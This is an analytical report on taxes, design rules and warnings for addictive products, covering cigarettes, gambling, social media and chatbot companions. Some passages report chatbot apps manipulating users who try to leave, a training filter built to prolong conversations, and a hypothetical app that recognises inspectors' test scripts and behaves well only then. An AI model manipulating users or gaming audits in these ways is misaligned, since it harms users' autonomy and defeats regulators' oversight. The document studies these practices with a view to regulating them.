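Some people stay on a social network although they would prefer that it didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this by giving American college students two kinds of choice with real money at stake. In one, a student says how much she would need to be paid to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else keeps theirs. In the other, she says what it would be worth to her if the other students at her university deactivated theirs too.

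In their 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted an average of $59 to quit TikTok for a month while others stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone quit, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. The $59 overstates TikTok's value to students because part of it is compensation for being the only one who misses the jokes, a disadvantage that TikTok itself creates. The researchers call this situation a collective trap.

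The trap differs from dependence because a student caught in it may use TikTok exactly as much as she planned. She would turn down a time limit that applied only to her but vote for one that applied to everybody. The trap also weakens the usual defence of competition, because a better app doesn't help her unless her friends move too. The experiment covered only students and two apps, and people may find it hard to imagine a campus without TikTok, so the dollar amounts are less certain than the reversal in sign.

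Chatbots seem to have much weaker effects of this kind because people mostly use them alone, though ChatGPT has group chats and Character.AI users share the characters they create. A student may also feel that she has to use an assistant because her classmates hand in better essays with one, even though she would prefer a course in which nobody did. That collective trap would involve reliance rather than dependence, and it would keep her using chatbots in general, not any one company's.

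Over time, if enough people talk to chatbots about their bad days, those who would rather talk to a friend may also find that fewer friends are used to listening. Nobody has measured this, and most people currently use chatbots for comfort too rarely for it to matter much.

Unlike Instagram, a companion app has no network of friends to bring a user back, so it has to rely on the AI character to keep her.

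## Have taxes on addictive goods worked, and could chatbots be taxed?

Governments have taxed tobacco and alcohol for centuries, mostly as a dependable source of money, since people keep buying them when the price goes up. A tax meant to protect buyers works only if it makes them use less. Cigarettes, cheap alcohol and sugary drinks provide good evidence on when that happens. Chatbots are harder to tax in this way because most people pay nothing for them.

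### The right tax for a cost that people ignore

A corrective tax charges buyers for harm they would otherwise ignore. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023) explain in *Sin Taxes* that its size should depend on how far buyers underestimate the harm to themselves, not on the total harm. A smoker who knows the risks and smokes exactly as much as she would choose beforehand has no internality (harm to herself that she fails to take into account) for the tax to correct, even if smoking kills her.

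The formula comes from asking what happens when a government raises the tax slightly. Let t be the tax per unit, γᵢ the cost per unit that person i ignores, and sᵢ the number of units she gives up when the tax rises by one. The last unit she buys seems to her to be worth exactly what she pays for it, but it is really worth γᵢ less. If she gives it up, she gains γᵢ and the government loses t in revenue, so the net gain is γᵢ − t. The government should keep raising the tax until these gains, added up over everyone who cuts back, reach zero:

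t = Σ sᵢγᵢ / Σ sᵢ

This is the average harm to themselves that people ignore, weighted toward those who respond more strongly to price. If use also harms other people, the government adds that harm, averaged in the same way. The formula treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone and to the government.

In the earlier example, temptation of 20 a minute led a man to use a product for 125 minutes a day instead of 100. A tax of 20 a minute would cancel the temptation and bring him back to (80 + 20 − 20)/0.8 = 100 minutes. But the woman who used it for 125 minutes because she liked it more would also drop to 100, losing 25 minutes that she was right to want.

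### One rate for different people

Now suppose half of the users feel no temptation, half feel a temptation of 40, and all are otherwise like the man. The average is still 20, so the formula still gives a tax of 20.

| | No temptation | Temptation of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Best use, in minutes a day | 100 | 100 |
| Use without a tax | 100 | 150 |
| Use with a tax of 20 | 75 | 125 |
| Daily loss without a tax | 0 | 1,000 |
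| Daily loss with a tax of 20 | 250 | 250 |

Without a tax, the tempted users spend 50 minutes too long, and each of those minutes costs them 20 on average. With the tax, everyone is 25 minutes from the best amount, and each of those minutes costs 10 on average. No other single rate does better, although this one is too low for the tempted half and too high for the other half.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, explain why such a compromise can work well. A self-controlled person first gives up minutes she barely valued, while a tempted person first gives up the minutes that harmed him most. In the example, a tax of only 4 would leave each untempted user 10 a day worse off and each tempted user 190 a day better off.

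They also show that everyone can come out ahead if the government returns the money in equal shares. With a tax of 20, an untempted user pays 1,500 a day in tax, a tempted user pays 2,500, and each gets back 2,000. The untempted user gains 500 in cash but loses 250 by using the product too little, while the tempted user loses 500 in cash but avoids 750 of harm, so both end up 250 better off.

All this depends on tempted people responding to the price. If they responded half as strongly as the others, the best tax would fall from 20 to about 13. If they didn't respond at all, it would be zero, because a tax would take their money without changing what they do. Schmacker and Smed (2020) give the theory's usual condition that people with low self-control must respond to price at least as much as people with high self-control. If they respond more, the best tax is higher than the average temptation.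 Haavio and Kotakorpi (2007), in *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes*, find that under mild conditions the best tax does exceed the average distortion from self-control problems.

O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest a "sin licence" as a way to avoid taxing everyone at a single rate. People pay the tax unless they have bought a cheap licence in advance. Someone who doesn't expect to want the product next week has no reason to buy a licence, so she will face the full tax if she is tempted. This works less well when people can't predict what they will want, or when they buy the licence in a weak moment. A chatbot plan with a fixed monthly allowance is a little like a licence, except that the company will usually sell more to anyone who runs out.

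### Cigarettes

In 2001, Gruber and Köszegi estimated that even a modest self-control problem among smokers justified a cigarette tax at least a dollar a pack higher than if smokers were the consistent planners Becker and Murphy described. American governments soon raised cigarette taxes by more than a dollar a pack, though not necessarily for that reason. Donald Kenkel, an economist at Cornell University, reports that the average excise tax rose from 65 cents a pack in 2000 to just over $2.50 in 2015, and the average price from about $3 to $6.25.

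The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 23% to 15% over the same period, but the tax was only one cause. Many states also banned smoking in bars and workplaces, and the public became less tolerant of smoking. Older research suggested that a 10% price rise reduces cigarette consumption in rich countries by about 4%. A review by IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, found that young people responded more than adults, with few exceptions. The National Cancer Institute's *The Economics of Tobacco and Tobacco Control* also reports that large tax rises can affect young people especially strongly.

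According to Kenkel, American studies of the period since 2000 generally find that smokers, including young ones, respond less to price than economists had thought. Perhaps the people a higher price could persuade had already quit. Older studies may also have mistaken the effect of public opinion for the effect of taxes, because states where people disapproved of smoking were more likely to raise cigarette taxes.

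A tax does less good when people respond to it less strongly, but a weaker response doesn't by itself lower the right rate. If everyone responds half as strongly, the formula gives the same rate. Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of Tobacco Regulation* (2022) also reports that more than two-thirds of smokers say they want to quit, so there is still plenty of unwanted smoking to prevent.

Smokers can also avoid a tax without smoking less. Australia has some of the highest cigarette taxes in the world, but its revenue from them fell by more than half between 2019–20 and 2024–25, largely because smokers turned to illegal tobacco. Officials estimate that illegal sales now make up at least half of the market. Other smokers switch to e-cigarettes, which is good for their health, but making e-cigarettes expensive too can discourage switching. Researchers estimated that fewer adult smokers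 quit after Minnesota put a heavy tax on e-cigarettes.

### Cheap alcohol and sugary drinks

Scotland has set a minimum price for alcohol since May 2018, at first 50 pence per unit (10 millilitres of pure alcohol). The policy raises the price of the cheapest strong drinks, which heavy drinkers buy most, but it is not a tax because retailers keep the extra money. Public Health Scotland's evaluation found that alcohol sales fell by about 3%, while deaths caused entirely by alcohol were 13.4% lower than they would otherwise have been, about 150 fewer a year. The largest reductions were in the poorest areas.

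That estimate relies on a comparison with England, and part of the period it covers fell during the coronavirus pandemic, when drinking habits changed in both countries. Scotland's alcohol deaths still rose after 2019 and reached a 15-year high in 2023, so the claim is that they would have risen further without the policy. The evaluation found no clear evidence that people dependent on alcohol drank less, and some of them cut back on food to pay for alcohol. Higher prices may therefore help the people with the worst problem least.

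Britain's soft drinks levy, which also began in 2018, worked mainly by changing the product. Producers paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence a litre from 5 grams, and 24 pence from 8 grams. They had two years' notice, and many used it to change their recipes, so people could keep buying the same brand and consume less sugar. The share of drinks above the 5-gram line fell from about half to 15% by early 2019. A year after the levy began, households were buying as much soft drink as researchers would have expected without the levy, but it contained about 10% less sugar.

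American cities mostly tax sugary drinks by volume, so removing some of the sugar doesn't lower a producer's tax. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky estimate that the best national tax would be 1 to 2 cents an ounce, close to what these cities charge. In an earlier paper, *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* (2019), they calculate that the best tax for a single city could be up to 60% lower, because people can shop outside the city.

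Poorer Americans drink more sugary drinks, so they pay more of the tax. But they also benefit more from drinking less, because they overvalue the drinks by about 1.1 cents an ounce, compared with 0.8 cents for the richest households, and respond to the price about as strongly as richer households do. The three economists find that the average household at every income level gains from the tax. Nobody has made such an estimate for chatbots, so it isn't clear which income groups would gain or lose from a tax on them.

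### Taxing a product that is free

A tax on a chatbot company's revenue leaves the price of a free chatbot at zero. The tax therefore gives users no new reason to cut back, and can help them only by changing what the company does.

An extra hour of conversation adds to profit only if the revenue it brings in, r, exceeds the compute cost, c. If the government takes a share t of advertising revenue, the company keeps (1 − t)r, and it stops wanting more hours only when

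(1 − t)r < c

In the earlier invented example, an extra hour of conversation earns 9 cents in advertising and costs 5 cents in computing. A 10% tax on advertising revenue would reduce the company's gain from that hour from 4 cents to 3.1, so the company would still want it. The hour would lose money only if the tax exceeded 44%, or 89% if computing fell to 1 cent an hour. An advertising tax should therefore discourage long use more effectively on a chatbot than on a social network, where an extra hour costs almost nothing to supply, but it will lose this advantage as computing gets cheaper.

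A lower tax can still deter a company from building an expensive feature. If a feature costs 3.5 cents for each hour of conversation it adds, the 10% tax makes it unprofitable.

Some economists want a tax high enough to make companies give up advertising. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, Acemoglu and Johnson propose a flat 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. They argue that breaking up the big platforms wouldn't help if the pieces kept the same business model. In 2021, Paul Romer proposed a rising scale, with no tax on the first $5 billion of American revenue and a rate of more than 70% on revenue above $60 billion. Romer wants companies to avoid the tax by changing how they operate. A company with $60 billion in advertising revenue would owe about $22 billion, and could save all of it by switching to subscriptions or $12 billion by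 splitting in two.

Romer worries mainly about the political power of Google and Facebook. Smaller firms may well be less dangerous in that respect, but they aren't necessarily better for users' self-control. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, splitting a company can make its services more addictive, because the new companies compete with each other for users' time.

Neither plan fits chatbots well at the moment. ChatGPT's advertising revenue, at an annual rate of $3 billion worldwide, falls below Romer's threshold. Acemoglu and Johnson's tax would cost OpenAI at most $1.25 billion a year at that rate, even if Americans saw every ad. Companion apps earn far too little from advertising to reach either threshold. Companies that gave up advertising would also still have an incentive to hold their users, since they could earn money from subscriptions and in-app purchases.

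### Advertising taxes in court

American states have tried much lower rates, mostly to raise money. Maryland passed the first tax on digital advertising in 2021, with rates from 2.5% to 10% depending on a company's worldwide revenue. ABC News' *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026) reports that the Maryland Tax Court struck it down on 14 August 2026 and ordered the state to repay Apple, Google and Peacock TV. The court found that the tax violated the Constitution and the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that stops states from taxing online commerce when they don't tax its offline equivalent. The state's legislative leaders expect the case to continue.

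Other states have kept trying to tax digital advertising. MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 31 such bills in 11 states this year, and Utah and Illinois each passed one. Utah hopes to avoid Maryland's legal problem by taxing "targeted" ads, meaning those chosen with data about the individual. It sets the money aside for youth programmes. The February version of the bill set a rate of 4.7% and covered only companies that got at least half of their revenue from such ads, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Utah Republicans Advance Digital Ad Tax Bill, With Reservations* (2026). That condition would almost certainly have exempted OpenAI, which also gets revenue from its 50 million subscribers.

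From 1 January 2027, Illinois will tax targeted advertising at 10% and charge the first state fee on social media platforms, according to *3 New Taxes for the Digital Age* by Staats (2026), who testified against both. Platforms with more than 100,000 users in Illinois will pay between 10 and 50 cents per user per month, depending on their size, and may not pass the cost on to users.

Because the fee doesn't depend on time, a platform owes the same for someone who uses it once a month as for someone who uses it every night. If anything, the fee makes light users less worth having. It is also large for a business that earns little from each user. Character.AI took in about 26 cents per monthly user in its best month, and the middle Illinois rate is 25 cents.

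This law covers sites where people with accounts create, share and view each other's content. Character.AI might even count as a social media platform under that definition, because its users share the characters they make. A private conversation with an assistant fits less easily.

The Illinois taxes may never take effect. NetChoice, a technology industry group, sued in September to strike down both (MediaPost, *NetChoice Sues To Strike Down Illinois Taxes On Targeted Ads, Social Platforms*, 2026). The group is also suing Chicago over a similar city tax, which has raised more than the city expected (Stapleton, *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan*, 2026). Techdirt's *Illinois' Social Media Tax Is A Modern Stamp Act* (2026) compares the state fee to Britain's 1765 tax on printed matter in its American colonies. Colorado's legislature passed a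 tax on online games likely to attract young people, but the governor vetoed it, partly out of concern for artistic expression.

### Tokens, hours or design

A House bill from August 2026 would tax AI itself, through either a tax on the value of the tokens that AI models process, starting at 2%, or a tax on revenue from AI services, starting at 3%, whichever raises more (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for jobs. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) lists many more options. His summary gives aims such as discouraging layoffs and making data centres pay for the costs they impose on communities.

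A token tax would slightly discourage long conversations, even with free chatbots, because it would act like a rise in compute costs. But it would fall mostly on people it isn't meant to target. An evening's conversation with a companion character may run to a few thousand words, while an AI model working on a large program can process millions of tokens in an afternoon.

A tax on each hour of conversation would be more precise. The table shows what the company gains from one more hour in the same invented example, where computing costs 5 cents an hour.

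| How the company earns money | No tax | 50% tax on advertising revenue | Levy of 5 cents an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ads an hour at 1.5 cents each | +4 cents | −0.5 cents | −1 cent |
| Flat subscription | −5 cents | −5 cents | −10 cents |
| In-app purchases, with $5 spent every 20 hours | +20 cents | +20 cents | +15 cents |

The hourly levy would make long conversations less profitable under every revenue model, though it would have to exceed 20 cents to remove the incentive that in-app purchases create to prolong them. It would not help a subscriber who talks for twenty minutes a day and can't bring herself to cancel. A user could also avoid it by running an open model on her own computer.

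The formula's tax is meant to correct the user's own choice, so she would have to pay it herself. Temptation was estimated at $1.09 an hour in the 2020 phone experiment, so the tax would be $1.09 an hour if chatbots were equally tempting. Someone who used the apps for 129 minutes a day, the average after subtracting the excess use that time limits removed, would pay about $49 over three weeks to prevent a loss that the researchers estimated at $4.62. The government could return the money, but a tax ten times as large as the harm would be hard to defend to voters. The tax would also apply to useful hours. A novelist who has no problem with temptation but spends six hours a day revising a manuscript with a chatbot would owe $6.54 a day.

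Britain's soft drinks levy suggests a more promising approach: tax a product's design and let companies avoid the tax by changing it. A government could set the rate by the share of users' goodbyes that an app answers manipulatively. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit, that share ranged from zero for Flourish to 59% for PolyBuzz. Suppose apps below 5% paid nothing, those between 5% and 20% paid 2% of their revenue, and the rest paid 5%. Flourish would pay nothing, Chai 2% and Character.AI 5%, and the latter two could lower their bills by manipulating fewer users who try to leave. Unlike an advertising tax, this levy would also cover apps that make their money from in-app purchases.

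But sugar is much easier to measure than manipulation. A can of lemonade contains the same amount of sugar in the laboratory as in the shop, whereas a chatbot answers each person differently and its maker can change it overnight. Chatbot makers could also replace one manipulative tactic with another, as many drinks producers replaced sugar with sweeteners. They could stop using messages that beg users to stay at the end of a conversation, for example, and send a wistful notification the next morning instead.

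Taxing a longer list of features would create another problem, because some of them are also useful. The Addictive Design Act, a House bill from July 2026 that would fine companies for offering certain features to minors, counts avatars, typing bubbles and the use of personal information from past conversations as potentially addictive, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026). A tax on memory, for example, would discourage good uses such as sparing people from explaining their medical history twice.

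A regulator could measure temptation directly instead of drawing up a list. It could offer a random sample of each app's users the chance to pay for a time limit, and set the app's tax rate based on how much they would pay. But naive users wouldn't pay for a limit, so an app with many of them could get one of the lowest rates.

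## Have rules on product design worked?

A government that knows which feature causes harm can ban it instead of taxing it. Gambling regulators have the most experience with this. Inspectors can check a slot machine's maximum bet, and operators record players' losses, so the effects of a rule are fairly easy to see.

### Smaller bets in Britain, no slot machines in Norway

Until April 2019, people could stake up to £100 every 20 seconds on the roulette terminals in British betting shops. The government then cut the maximum to £2. Over the next year, players' losses on the terminals fell by 99%, from about £1.2 billion to £12 million, according to the Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (2020).

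Some players moved to other forms of gambling. Losses on another type of machine, which already had a £2 limit, rose by £435 million, and online losses rose by £426 million. Online gambling was growing anyway, but even if both increases came entirely from former terminal players, they replaced less than three-quarters of what players had lost on the terminals. Losses on all gambling except lotteries fell by 4.5%. The pandemic explains only part of that fall, since it closed venues for the last 11 days of the year.

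It is much less clear whether the cut reduced problem gambling. *FOBTs* (2022), a blog post critical of the reform, lists survey estimates of problem gambling that fell from 0.5% in 2018 to 0.3% in 2022. But the last survey found only 11 problem gamblers among 4,018 people, and the post points out that a change that small could easily be due to chance. Betting shops also called the police less often after the cut, though GGB News' *Reduced Stakes Reduced Calls to Police from Bookies* reports the regulator's view that shop closures and falling crime contributed.

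In 2001, more than 100 private companies ran about 19,000 slot machines in Norway, many of them in grocery stores and bus stations. The government banned banknotes in the machines in July 2006 and removed the machines a year later. From 2009, the state-owned company Norsk Tipping installed about a fifth as many terminals, which require a personal player card and enforce a loss limit.

*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) tracked the change through phone surveys of about 28,000 people. The table shows its estimates of how many people had taken part in each kind of gambling in the previous year.

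| | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines or the new terminals | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign gambling websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino games, slots and bingo | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |

Slot machines brought in 45% of Norwegian gambling revenue in 2005. By 2008 total revenue had fallen by 33%, so other gambling had made up for only about a quarter of the lost slot machine revenue. Calls to the national helpline fell from 2,100 to 657 over the same three years.

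The share of Norwegians with at least a moderate gambling problem fell from 5.5% in 2005 to 3.0% in 2013, then rose to 4.5% in 2019. The surveys used different methods, and fewer people were gambling in Sweden and Denmark too, so Norway's removal of slot machines from grocery stores can't be credited with the whole decline. But slot machine play fell so suddenly that there is little doubt the removal caused that drop. The later rise in problem gambling came as gambling spread on phones, which gave people a substitute for the machines.

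Even the ban on banknotes cut slot machine turnover by 40%, according to *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* reports that the share of teenagers who gambled at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the share who gambled at least 20 times. The small inconvenience of having to find coins seems to have affected the heaviest players most.

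Removing some machines and leaving plenty of others is less promising. Gambling revenue rose after South Australia capped the number of machines per venue, according to the same review. But when Finnish slot machines closed, people mostly did not switch to other gambling. *The effects of limiting access to gambling* (Buri, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) found some switching among heavy gamblers, but even they gambled less overall.

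### Changing the game but leaving it on the phone

Chatbot rules are unlikely to take the product off the market, so Britain's rules for online slot games are a closer comparison. Since October 2021, each spin has had to last at least 2.5 seconds, and companies may not offer autoplay or celebrate a "win" that is no larger than the stake. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* found less intense play and fewer long sessions, with no sizeable move to other products. But players were no better at stopping when they meant to, which was the closest thing to dependence that the regulator measured. The regulator could not tell whether problem gambling had changed.

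Limiting bets may reduce gambling harm more than slowing play does. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* describes a study of three changes to gaming machines. Only lowering the maximum bet to $1 showed signs of reducing harm. People on those machines played for less time, lost less money, and drank and smoked less while playing.

A limit has to be low enough to affect what people do, though. Since spring 2025, British adults have been able to stake at most £5 on each spin of an online slot, or £2 if they are under 25. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) shows that losses on online slots were still 12% higher in early 2026 than a year earlier. More people were playing, and losses per session fell only from £4.01 to £3.82, although some companies had changed how they measured a session. At 124 spins a session, players lost about 3 pence a spin on average, so most were probably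 never staking anything near £5. The limit may still protect the few who were. The Gambling Commission expects the first findings of a formal evaluation by the end of 2026.

Physical machines are also slower to change than chatbots, whose makers could apply a new rule to every user at once. Britain will require time and loss limits on new gaming machines from June 2027 but has exempted existing ones, according to *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (Tupikova, 2026).

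### The ban that most games ignored

A loot box is a random reward that players buy in a video game. In 2018, Belgium's gambling regulator declared that paid loot boxes broke existing gambling law and threatened to prosecute companies that sold them. Nintendo, EA and Valve stopped selling them there, according to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*.

Most other companies kept selling loot boxes. Xiao (2023), in *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work*, examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in mid-2022 and found that 82% sold them. Among games rated suitable for children of 12 and over, the figure was 80%. Belgium's justice minister accepted the result.

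80 Level's *Study Shows Belgium's Loot Boxes Ban Proved Ineffective* reports Xiao's concern that when law-abiding companies withdraw their games, games that break the law replace them. Parents may also assume that the games still on sale are safe. An unenforced ban can therefore make a market worse, because only the companies that obey it lose sales.

One researcher could find the feature by looking through the games, so it was not hard to define or detect. The regulator lacked the money to pursue a long list of publishers, many of them abroad. By contrast, Norway had replaced more than 100 operators with one state company, and Britain can take away a betting shop's licence.

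Belgium might have done better by targeting the app stores. Nearly everyone gets phone games from Apple or Google, so imposing a duty on those two companies would have replaced hundreds of inspections. A Belgian court referred a case against Apple to the EU's Court of Justice in 2025, but the parties settled, according to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*.

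General assistants resemble Norway's market more than Belgium's, because a few large companies account for most of the use. Companion apps are more like phone games in Belgium. There are many of them, a small firm can build one on another company's model, and a user who dislikes a restriction can download a different app. App stores could enforce rules on these apps too, but not on models that people run on their own computers.

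### What a warning can do

Warnings cost less to impose than changes to the product, and their effects are usually small. In a 2016 American trial, Noel Brewer and colleagues put either pictures of the harm from smoking or the usual text warnings on the cigarette packs of 2,149 smokers. After four weeks, 5.7% of the picture group had gone at least a week without smoking, compared with 3.8% of the text group. That difference of about one person in 50 is worthwhile for a measure that costs almost nothing.

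At first glance, messages that interrupt gambling seem to have a larger effect. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) pooled the available studies and found an average effect on behaviour of about half a standard deviation. If that held in ordinary life, the average player who saw a message would gamble with more restraint than about 69% of those who saw none.

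The encouraging results from studies of messages shown to gamblers probably don't hold outside the laboratory. *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers* points out that several of these studies were small and took place in laboratories. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths tested messages on a real gambling site, where players saw one after 1,000 slot games in a row. A plain message ended 0.67% of these sessions immediately. A fuller message, which told players among other things that few people play so long, ended 1.39%, about twice as many, but players still continued in about 99% of sessions.

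Norsk Tipping also uses limits that players can't dismiss. Its customers may lose no more than 20,000 kroner a month (about €1,700), or 2,000 if they are 18 to 20, and some games have mandatory breaks, according to *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*. In *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*, a survey of 2,352 customers, four-fifths approved of the loss limit, and very few said they had gambled elsewhere after reaching their limits. The second result is less certain, because people may not admit to a gambling company that they use its rivals.

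### The case against TikTok's feed

The EU's Digital Services Act takes a broader approach than gambling law. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 of the Act require the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take effective measures against them. The Act doesn't list forbidden features.

The European Commission has issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok under the Act this year. The first, in February, concerned addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations. The Commission found that constantly rewarding people with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The second, in July, concerned the protection of minors.

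The third, on 6 November, concerned "rabbit holes". In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that people who watch videos about sadness or body image get more and more of them. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that regulators want TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to the preferences users state. TikTok already has a "not interested" button, which the Commission judged ineffective.

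Officials described this as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, and one said it was "addressing a business model" (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The demand addresses the cause, because a stated preference is more likely than viewing time to come from the deliberate side of the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

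The case has not yet produced evidence that the rules work, because none of the three findings is final. More than two years after the investigation began, TikTok can still respond to the findings, which it calls false. A fine could reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, met its reported sales target of $186 billion for 2025. The slow pace is therefore a bigger weakness than the size of the penalty.

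These duties also apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Character.AI had fewer than half that many worldwide.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, prohibits social media platforms from showing anyone under 18 a feed selected using that person's data, or sending notifications about it between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees. Platforms can be fined up to $5,000 per violation. The Act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules, and by the end of 2025 she had published only a draft. Once in effect, the Act would do little about chatbots, because a private conversation is not a feed.

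American courts have limited how far such laws can go. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a similar law on feeds, but blocked a provision that would have hidden the number of "likes" from minors by default, which it treated as a restriction on the content of speech. A rule about what a chatbot may say regulates speech more directly than a rule about scrolling, so it may face the same objection.

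### The first rules for companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions has been in force since 5 November 2025 and protects adults as well as minors. Companies must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of each conversation, though they need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours during longer conversations. Companies that break the law face penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million over a year. The yearly maximum is slightly more than Character.AI's revenue in its best month, but would have little effect on OpenAI.

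To count as a companion under the law, a system must remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that asks about feelings only when the user raises them might therefore fall outside the law, even though most people who seek emotional support from AI use general assistants.

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, uses a wider definition that includes chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs. Its three-hourly reminder applies only when the company knows the user is a minor, but must also suggest taking a break. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The legislature kept the reminder but removed a requirement that companies take reasonable steps to prevent companion chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more.

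Three hours is a long time between notices. Character.AI's users averaged 80 minutes a day, according to its chief executive, so a typical day on the app wouldn't trigger a second notice. A student who starts chatting at ten at night and means to stop at eleven would get the second notice at one in the morning. The evidence on gambling messages suggests that she would probably keep chatting. The notice would also remind her that the chatbot isn't human, which she already knows.

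No published study seems to have measured whether either law has changed how long people talk to AI companions or how easily they stop. A company could find out fairly simply by randomly varying when its reminders appear, for instance after 30 minutes, one hour or three hours, and comparing how long conversations last and how many people stop when they had planned to.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published much more ambitious draft measures for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally. The measures would bar companies from designing these services to replace social contact or induce dependence. Companies would have to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene when someone showed signs of addiction. After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up would have to suggest a pause. Emotional companionship services would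 also have to make leaving easy and stop promptly when a user asked to leave.

The duty to detect dependence is the hardest part to carry out well. A company can see how long people use its product and what they write, but not how much use they would have chosen beforehand. It might flag a novelist working to a deadline and miss someone who has tried to quit but never mentions it. It would also have to analyse intimate conversations, and the people who most need to confide in someone may have the most reason to worry about that.

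### Writing a rule for something that talks

A £2 limit on a betting terminal is the same for every player. A chatbot often keeps users coming back through its wording, which differs from one user to the next, so a rule can't simply name a feature for the company to remove. The rule has to require tests of how the chatbot behaves and set a limit on how often it may fail them.

A ban on manipulative replies to users' goodbyes is the easiest such rule to test, because an inspector could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit, which used 200 goodbyes per app. If the law allowed manipulation 5% of the time, 200 goodbyes would be enough to show clearly that an app with Chai's rate of 13.5% broke the rule, but not to distinguish 7% from 5% reliably. An app with no manipulative replies in 200 goodbyes, like Flourish, would very probably have a true rate below 1.5%.

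A company could program its app to recognise the inspector's script and behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars in emissions laboratories. Inspectors would need to vary their accounts and conversations, and check a sample of real users' conversations. The law would also have to decide who is responsible when a user has written a clingy character. The simplest answer is probably to let characters sulk within a story but require the app to break character when the user says she is leaving.

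The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's decisions, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A hint that keeps someone for an extra minute and a half is unlikely to meet that standard. A specific ban on such hints would be clearer, and users would lose almost nothing of value. Because it would apply to every company, none would lose users' time to a rival by complying. But it wouldn't cover anything before the user says goodbye, so it would probably have little effect on dependence.

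The evidence for default time limits is better. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, limits that people set for themselves cut use by 16%. A law could require each chatbot to ask new users how long they want to spend on it, then enforce the limit they choose, with changes taking effect the next day. A novelist could choose eight hours, and someone who wanted no limit could say so. An inspector would only need to check that the limit worked. The law would regulate hardly any speech, and the company would not have to guess who was dependent.

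Such a limit would be weaker if people could open another chatbot, as some gamblers moved to other machines. A limit set on the phone could cover several apps together, but not use on a laptop. A limit that adults choose also differs from one that the state sets for them. Virginia passed a law in 2025 that limits children under 16 to one hour a day on social media unless their parents change the limit, and NetChoice challenged it in court. A fixed hour for adults would face stronger objections, since it would stop people who are happy with their use.

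Changing how a chatbot says goodbye or limiting how long people can use it doesn't change what the company trains it to do. Regulators could demand to see the training goals, as the European Commission is in effect doing when it objects to viewing time. An auditor who read Chai's training records would have found at once that one of its filters was meant to prolong conversations.

A ban on that one goal would still let companies pursue others that work as well or better. Chai's filter against disliked replies also brought people back, but it probably improved the chatbot too, so a ban on anything that raises retention would go too far. China's draft avoids this problem by forbidding dependence as a goal, but few companies would state that goal in writing.

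An audit would therefore have to cover how a company chooses between finished versions, and whether it asks users if they are glad they spent the time. The thumbs-up ratings behind OpenAI's April 2025 update would have looked harmless in a list of goals. An auditor would have needed the test results and the staff's internal warnings to spot the problem with version HH.

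## Have age limits worked?

An age limit restricts who may use a product without changing the product, so it is easier to write than a rule about what a chatbot may say. Far more governments have tried age limits than such rules. Limits on alcohol and tobacco have measurably protected young people, even though many evade them, but limits on games and social media have so far changed much less.

### Why the young might need more protection

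Economists usually presume that adults are the best judges of what they want, but few would say the same of a fourteen-year-old. Allcott and colleagues suggest in their 2026 brief that young people may form habits more easily than adults and be less aware of their own self-control problems. The high-school smokers who wrongly expected to quit within five years fit that description.

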